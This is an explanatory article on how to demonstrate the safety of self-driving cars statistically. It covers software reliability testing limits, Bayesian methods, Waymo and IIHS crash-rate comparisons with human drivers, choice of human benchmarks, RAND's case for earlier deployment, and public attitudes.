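The benchmark is also rough. RAND's rate covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile, while Waymo's published comparisons cover city streets. Waymo also counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than people killed, and a fatal crash can involve several vehicles or kill several people. A benchmark that matched on these points would change the thresholds in the table. Waymo has published fatality benchmarks of this kind and plans to use them once it calculates that a real difference would probably be detectable.

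### One failure in a billion hours

The target for airliners is much harder to meet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that their critical systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for a single unit running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand units.

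A target this strict makes sense because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that only just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in such a fleet over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined the obvious shortcuts and found that none worked (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Testing more copies helps, but not enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

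Testers can also fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% over six rounds of repair. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to these figures and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met an aviation target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

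A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers could measure the rate of joint failures directly, but when the target is one in a billion, this takes as long as testing the whole system.

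Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer began with no view about its failure rate, treating every value as equally plausible. After the clean run, high rates have become less plausible, and the probability density of a rate λ is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). A system with rate λ survives a further time *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

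chance of surviving a further time *t* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand, and about a 9% chance of another ten thousand. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require observing that many failure-free hours first.

The two researchers concede that nobody starts out so ignorant, but they show that starting with an opinion does not solve the problem. If an observer believes after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has even odds of lasting a million hours, they must have thought the odds nearly even before the test. In one of their examples the observer started at 46%, so the test added very little.

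Engineers could still build a system that fails less than once in a billion hours, but they couldn't show that they had done so until many copies had been in service for years. Aviation authorities responded by setting no numerical failure rate for software and certifying it on how well it was developed and checked. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice, though worthwhile, doesn't measure how often the product fails.

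Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought the basic argument still held. Faster computers had made it possible to run far more simulated tests, but the result depended more on whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checking program detected every failure. They also corrected readers who credited them with a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can feasibly collect.

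### What earlier evidence can save

The zero-failure rule ignores everything engineers knew before the trial. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which the analyst updates as results come in. But when a trial produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a full distribution.

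Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to driverless cars. The assessor states a target failure rate, ε, and a confidence, θ, that the car already meets it. The assessor also states a floor, a rate so low that no real car could beat it. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

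For a record with no deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly on the target and the rest just above *p*, the limit that the assessor wants to rule out. A car that barely misses the limit is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. Reaching 95% confidence then takes

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

miles. Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% confident at the start needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

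The formula also shows that the required mileage depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who starts with 49% confidence needs about as many miles as RAND calculated, and one who starts with 95% needs none. The method saves driving only to the extent that earlier work justifies the prior.

A 90% prior that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a very strong claim. A track record of similar products could support it. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this. If a development process has met its target in all *n* of its past projects, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in eight projects. But proving by driving alone that each of those cars was a hundred times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death per car design.

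Zhao and colleagues hope to rely on a different argument. A driverless car can include a fairly simple safety subsystem that stops the car, and engineers may be able to check it by conventional methods even if they can't check the learned software. The 69-million-mile figure is then only as convincing as the case for the subsystem's reliability.

With a strong prior, a single death also greatly increases the number of miles required. For the same claim and the same 90% prior, the theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 435 million under the simple rule. The assessor never said how far below the target the good cars' death rate might be, so the theorem assumes the least favourable case, which is that good cars are almost perfect. A death is then overwhelming evidence that this car isn't one of them. An assessor who could justify a higher minimum death rate for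 the good cars would need fewer miles.

### When clean miles count for less

Every calculation so far treats each mile as an independent trial of the same system in the same conditions. In real driving, consecutive miles often share conditions, so mistakes can cluster. A car that misjudges wet roads may make several mistakes in one storm and none for the rest of the month.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to tests whose results may be correlated. Their model adds the probability that one failure will immediately follow another, and the assessor states how likely it is that failures cluster. In one example, an assessor is initially 75% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Every test without a failure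 raises the assessor's confidence if the demands are independent, but if the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises for a while and then falls, even though the system never fails.

This fall in confidence makes sense because even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost never complete a million without a failure. A less reliable system could do so if the test hid its failures, for instance because the test cases were too easy or the checking program missed errors. The longer the clean run, the more likely this explanation becomes. A few isolated failures can help, because they are evidence that failures don't come in long runs, and the assessor's confidence can then keep growing.

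For a system simple enough that it could contain no faults, the model shows confidence reaching a limit instead of falling. An assessor who starts out 70% sure that the system is perfect and 10% sure that its failures cluster cannot exceed about 87.5% confidence by watching it succeed. Raising confidence further requires a different kind of evidence, such as a check of the test equipment.

The software also has to stay the same. Test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a useful comparison. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Jang, who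 studies how insurers should price coverage for self-driving cars, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk.

A record from one set of conditions is also weaker evidence about another. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five urban areas with little snow, so they provide almost no evidence about driving in a Boston winter. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a move to a new city might require. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the assessor is 99% confident that it will be at least as safe in another. The company then needs about 19 million more miles without a death in the new city to make the same claim there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. That is more than twice what the first city took, because the assessor began there with 90% confidence that the car met a very strict target and has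 a weaker belief about how the second city compares.

### One program in a thousand cars

A company with 1,000 identical cars collects miles 1,000 times as fast as a company with one. For many kinds of failure, each of these miles is as much evidence as a mile driven by a single car. A child running out from behind a van in Phoenix is unrelated to a cyclist swerving in Austin, so each encounter is a separate test of the same program.

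A single fault or condition can make many copies of a system fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, identical self-driving cars can all make the same mistake when a faulty software update arrives or a network goes down. Human drivers also face shared conditions, such as ice storms and power cuts, but their responses vary.

Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers makes a dangerous error on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Together they will make about one error a day, or 730 in two years, which is enough to measure the rate. Now suppose that 1,000 identical cars also fail on one day in 1,000, but always on the same day, because a single rare condition makes their program fail. The average failure rate is the same, but the fleet has a 48% chance of having no failures in two years.

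Its owner would then have 730,000 car-days without a failure. Applying the zero-failure rule to that figure would put the failure rate below one in 243,000 car-days, although the true rate is one in 1,000. The rare condition has had only 730 days on which to appear, so the owner can claim only that it occurs on fewer than one day in 243. Doubling the fleet would double the car-days but would not change the one-in-243 limit.

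## What do the crash records of driverless cars show?

Waymo has driven enough miles to measure how often its cars are in crashes that injure people, but not yet how often they are in fatal ones. Finding a comparable rate for human drivers is harder. When researchers compare similar crashes on similar roads, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's overall reported rate is higher than the human one. Jang counted 648 reported Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or 5.59 per million miles, while US police reports show about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles for human drivers. These two rates aren't comparable, because companies have to report many minor collisions that no driver would report to the police.

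### Building a fair comparison

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires a crash count and a mileage for each. Waymo's crash count comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which automated driving was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, companies had to report contact that caused any damage, and one reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The rules now exempt many crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, but not those in which the company's car struck another vehicle or was the only vehicle involved. No data on human drivers follow the same rule, so Waymo (2025) announced in its release notes that it would stop making comparisons that include crashes of every severity.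 It now focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

Waymo supplies its own mileage, counted in what it calls rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger. For human drivers, it uses police reports and official mileage estimates from the same counties. It limits the human data to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways.

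NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by counting 100 human crashes for every 68 reported, which raises the human injury crash rate by about 47%. The correction relies on a national estimate, and reporting habits vary between places. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with the correction, and would still have about 74% fewer without it.

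Location also affects the comparison, because taxi trips cluster in busy districts where people crash more often. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and gives most weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most. In data through July 2024, this raised the human rate for injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

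A subtler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A driverless car then travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. The company records one crash in 100 miles, which looks twice as bad, although every driver had one collision after 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles on both sides corrects the mistake, because the human drivers then have two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, the same rate as the driverless car. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the mistake would make any driverless fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

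These steps follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which researchers from Waymo, the insurance industry and universities wrote. Under the checklist, studies should match the driverless and human data on crash severity, geography, road type and operating conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on measurement validity, describes such studies as stronger evidence than incident reports, which record crashes but not how many opportunities there were for a crash.

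The checklist also recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while an equal increase from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 92.1 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo publishes crash rates for these cities combined. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

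| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |

The result for crashes with a serious injury or death is the most important, but it rests on the fewest crashes. At 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have about 57 such crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 58 with the unrounded rate. Waymo had about three, with two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, three observed crashes are compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is therefore about 85% to 99%.

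This interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the estimated human rate, which more driving won't remove. Still, even at the top of the interval, that estimate would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers.

Some serious crashes may also be missing. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and it marks the case as unknown when it can't get the report in time. But about 40 cases would have to be missing to make the difference statistically insignificant.

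Results for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had a 15% chance of recording none.

### A second count, by insurers' researchers

Quartz (2026) reported that critics have called for more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo. The most thorough so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. The study addressed the reporting problem by removing the driverless crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers do not report.

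The researchers started with the reports that operators sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, was not really a crash, or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these.

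Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The human average gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive the most. Weighting each city by Waymo's mileage instead lowers the human rate to 3.84, but Waymo's rate is still 67% lower than that.

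Judging what a reasonable person would do is subjective. The researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, but 16% of the crashes they judged too minor to count had some police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless crashes, the count would rise by about 49 and the rate to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

The judgements were independent of Waymo, but the mileage and crash descriptions were not. Teoh and Kidd also co-wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers.

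Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare other parties' claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human-driven cars. Jang reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than human-driven cars. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the safety equipment in newer cars explains little of the difference. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, where about 25 would be expected, the interval for the 92% reduction is wide, from about 71% to 99%.

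Claims are a better measure than crash counts of how often Waymo might be liable for a crash, because a driver who runs into a stationary Waymo usually has no claim against it.

### Why San Francisco and Austin look so different

The IIHS and Waymo results agree fairly well in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco or Austin. All rates here are per million miles.

| City | IIHS: crashes a person would report, Waymo against humans | Difference | Waymo: crashes with any injury, Waymo against humans | Difference |
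|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 against 4.63 | −76% | 0.56 against 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 against 2.40 | −35% | 0.67 against 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 against 4.01 | −71% | 0.86 against 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 3.60 against 3.48 | +3% | 0.52 against 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | not studied | – | 0.81 against 6.44 | −87% |

The San Francisco figures differ partly because the two columns cover different types of crashes. The IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 76% below the human one, much closer to Waymo's 90%.

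Most of the remaining gap comes from the different human crash rates used in the two comparisons. The human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS one. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than half of this fivefold difference. Geography probably explains much of the rest. The IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the denser city. Waymo also weights its human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most.

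Problems with California's records also make human drivers look better in the IIHS figure. Waymo notes that the state's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The IIHS data fit this: 53% of the human crashes recorded in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 instead of $1,000, explains some of that difference. A 29% jump in the official estimate of human mileage around San Francisco in 2024, possibly an error, also lowered the calculated human crash rate.

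The 35% figure is therefore probably too low for the streets Waymo uses. The 90% figure depends more on Waymo's adjustments, but the company publishes the mileage and human crash counts for each cell, so others can check them.

The IIHS result for Austin has a simpler explanation, which is that it is based on only two crashes in 0.56 million miles. That is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's later figure covers 21.1 million miles.

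Waymo's injury rate in the table also varies much less between cities (0.52 to 0.86) than the human rate does (1.95 to 6.71). A larger percentage reduction in San Francisco than in Los Angeles therefore mostly reflects how often people crash in San Francisco, and is not a sign that the software drives better there.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's advantage also depends heavily on the type of crash. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo gives these counts:

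| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

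Intersection crashes account for almost half of the injury crashes avoided. Rear-end crashes fell least and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most rear-end crashes involving a driverless Waymo, another vehicle runs into the Waymo. Among two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, driverless Waymos hit the vehicle in front only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times. That rate was 40% lower than for human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. A car has few ways to avoid being hit by a driver behind it who doesn't stop. If driverless cars were causing these crashes by braking abruptly, they should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are, and the study found no sign of that.

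The two sources seem to disagree about cyclists. The IIHS rate was 19% above the human rate, but it was based on three crashes, and its interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's count covers more than five times the distance and is better evidence, although it includes only crashes with injuries.

Calculating rates like these requires mileage data, which most operators don't publish. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by examining which types of crash driverless cars have, rather than how often they crash. Jang used a language model to sort reports from every US operator into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes, then compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes from the same years. Jang repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash and kept only the differences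 that appeared under all of them.

Two differences remained. First, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. Second, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended, while the two are equally common for human drivers.

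A type of crash can make up a smaller share of the total because other types have become more common, so these results can't show that driverless cars crash less. They are consistent with the drops Waymo measured in intersection and single-vehicle crashes per mile. The result for turns is also less certain than the other, because the federal data don't directly record such crashes and so can't be used to check the model's sorting.

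Jang's checks revealed a problem with the reports, which the operators write. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the written accounts. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. The IIHS researchers relied on the written accounts to decide who hit whom, so their count of Waymos striking other vehicles may be too low. This wouldn't affect their overall crash rate.

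### Limits of the record

All these rates come from city streets with little snow. The IIHS study excluded freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them during the study period, and Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers in these areas report to the police. The human crash rates also include drunk and distracted drivers, and whether the benchmark should include them is a separate question.

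Empty cars make the injury figures look better. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

But that gap concerns injuries per crash, and Waymo's main advantage is having fewer crashes. An airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. Teoh and colleagues add that carrying fewer people who could be hurt may be a real benefit, unless the empty trips increase traffic.

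Waymo and the IIHS both rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily. A small error in them would hardly matter, because the difference the IIHS found would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage about threefold. The bigger weakness is that outsiders can't easily break the miles down by time of day or by whether the car was carrying passengers.

Pooling all software versions could also hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over its first 220 million miles, and the figure was still 82% three months later, after about 51 million more miles. If the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the pooled reduction would have fallen only to about 79%, a change that is easy to overlook. A regulator watching for a bad software release needs the rate for each quarter, even though its margin of error is wider.

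Crash counts also miss harm that involves no collision. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights, a common-cause failure. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge (2026) noted that such incidents rarely appear in the data Waymo must report to the federal government. Illegally passing a stopped school bus, which led to a recall, doesn't appear there either unless the car hits something. Waymo's crash rates also leave out collisions between other vehicles that a Waymo car caused without being touched itself. The human data leave out drivers who cause crashes this way too, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it can't show how often this happens.

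### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Other American companies must report crashes but not miles driven. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash per mile.

A crash count is hard to interpret without the distance driven. The IIHS researchers found 53 incidents involving Amazon's Zoox up to the end of 2024 and judged that a person might have reported ten of them to the police. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 50 million miles and a terrible one over 500,000.

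Tesla publishes crash figures for its supervised driving software, which requires a person to watch the road and take over when needed. These figures measure the person and the software together. Because the person may prevent the crashes that a driverless car would have, the figures don't show how often Tesla's robotaxis crash.

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. NHTSA's order doesn't cover driving in China, so the data used in the American studies doesn't include their crashes there. The companies announce total rides or distance, but without a list of crashes over the same driving and a crash rate for local human drivers, researchers can't compare them with humans as they have compared Waymo.

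One company's results don't show that another company's driverless cars are safe. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that in San Francisco the driverless cars of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The comparison was possible because both companies had reported their mileage to a state regulator, but it was rough because it covered only about 750,000 driverless miles by Cruise and a million by Waymo. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operation that month.

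Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its miles by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also propose a single record for each crash, the same injury scale police use, and a ban on blacking out entire crash descriptions. Their method requires reading each account, which won't be feasible as fleets grow.

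## Compared with whom, and how much better is good enough?

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average human driver in the same cities. That average includes people who were drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones, so Waymo's lead over sober and attentive drivers must be smaller. Nobody can say exactly how much smaller, because mileage records don't show which drivers were impaired or distracted.

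The choice of comparison matters most for a driverless car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and cause 40% of fatal crashes. Everyone else then causes 60% of the crashes over 95% of the miles, a rate 37% below average. A driverless car that is 30% safer than average would save lives if it replaced drivers at random, but it would lead to more deaths if it replaced only sober, alert drivers.

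### From the average driver to an absolute limit

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter comparison that Waymo uses before releasing software. Waymo compares the software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger as it develops. The model's reaction times and evasive manoeuvres come from data on real drivers. In each simulated test, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and engineers compare the collisions and serious injuries that would occur with the software driving and with the model driving.

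Nobody drives like NIEON all the time, because every driver sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something. The engineers also try braking, swerving left and swerving right, and give the model whichever works best, while a person has to choose in an instant. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. This figure probably overstates the model's advantage over real drivers, because the reconstructions leave out every emergency in which a real driver avoided the crash.

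Matching NIEON is a demanding test of emergency reactions, but it doesn't cover sensor failures or dangerous situations the driverless car creates itself. Waymo also doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results can't be turned into a crash rate.

In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government consulted on a draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to Bourne's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2026). The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), proposes matching such drivers as the minimum. It argues that this is already a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who can drive well but don't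 always take care.

The draft lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, but sets no maximum crash rate. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target but decided that British fleets would be too small to test it soon. Crash statistics would also arrive only after a car had been authorised. These are good reasons not to set a target, but the department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is weaker for a machine than for a person. KataGo, for example, played like a champion in ordinary games but lost to amateurs who knew its weakness.

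If a developer uses human data, the draft requires the comparison to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published crash comparisons would not meet that requirement.

It is hard to compare an automated car with the best human drivers, because fatal crashes are too rare to show who those drivers are. Someone who drives 20,000 miles a year for 50 years covers a million miles, over which drivers at the American average would cause about 0.01 deaths. Even a spotless lifetime record is therefore almost no evidence that a driver is exceptional. Examiners can judge skill directly, however. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test for automated lane-keeping that defines a "careful and competent" driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. "Careful and competent" could therefore mean near-expert driving in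 the Netherlands but only above-average driving in Britain.

An absolute limit sets a maximum failure rate without comparing the system to human drivers. Aviation's limit for a critical system is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving. The two figures measure different things, but a limit close to aviation's would be far stricter than any standard based on ordinary drivers. Absolute limits are also useful where no human benchmark exists, as with most uses of autonomous weapons.

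A self-driving car can also be compared with other ways of making the same trip. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. A city choosing between robotaxis and more buses needs to know how robotaxis compare with buses more than how they compare with human drivers.

### RAND's case for not waiting

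A strict standard can cost lives by keeping a safer car off the road. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written RAND's study of test mileage, and David Groves modelled that cost in 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
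| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the United States by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The full report compared introducing cars that are 10% better than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% better. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the report's conclusion that introducing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term.

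Very little of this benefit comes from the years when the cars are only slightly safer. If cars that were 10% safer drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 185 of the roughly 37,000 annual road deaths at the time. Most of the benefit comes later, because the cars introduced early are 90% safer and already spreading by 2035, five years before those introduced late go on sale. The result therefore depends on Kalra and Groves's assumption that widespread use makes the cars improve faster.

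Waymo's history only partly supports that assumption. Its cars already crashed far less often than human drivers after about 50 million driverless miles, roughly one 60,000th of what Americans drive in a year. Some driving on public roads probably helped, but Waymo didn't need mass adoption to become much safer than average. A company can start with a small fleet and expand as the evidence improves. This approach loses fewer lives to delay than RAND's late scenario and exposes fewer people to an immature system than its early scenario.

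A rule that admits cars once they are 10% better would also be nearly impossible to apply. The cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths, according to the formula from RAND's earlier study.

Another objection is that the people whom driverless cars kill may not be the people whom human drivers would have killed. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance and driverless cars kill 90. Those 90 might all be among the 100, or they might all be people who would otherwise have lived. Someone who counts only deaths will see no difference between these cases. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose a new risk on people without their consent will find the second much harder to accept, although pedestrians don't consent to the risk from drunk drivers either.

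In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who argues for faster deployment by likening driverless cars to a treatment so effective that researchers stop the trial early. Researchers do this only when the benefit is overwhelming, so the analogy suits an 82% reduction in injury crashes much better than a hypothetical 10% reduction in deaths.

Kalra also warned that public anger over one crash might undo the benefits of early deployment by halting the industry, causing the greatest loss of life of all. Cruise's collapse in San Francisco after a single crash in 2023 suggests her worry was realistic, although Waymo kept operating. Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and said he had no influence on the work.

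### How much safer people want machines to be

In December 2024 DG Cities, a British consultancy, asked 1,000 people whether they would use a driverless car at various levels of safety. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that under 4% would use a car that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver, 37% would use one that was as safe, 57% one that was slightly safer, and about three in four one that was much safer.

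A second survey, in February 2025, asked about allowing the cars onto British roads in large numbers. Support was nearly twice as high if the cars would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as it was if they would leave them unchanged. People may therefore accept a modest safety improvement as a public policy but want a larger one before riding in the cars themselves.

American respondents were stricter in an earlier study. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason may be that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

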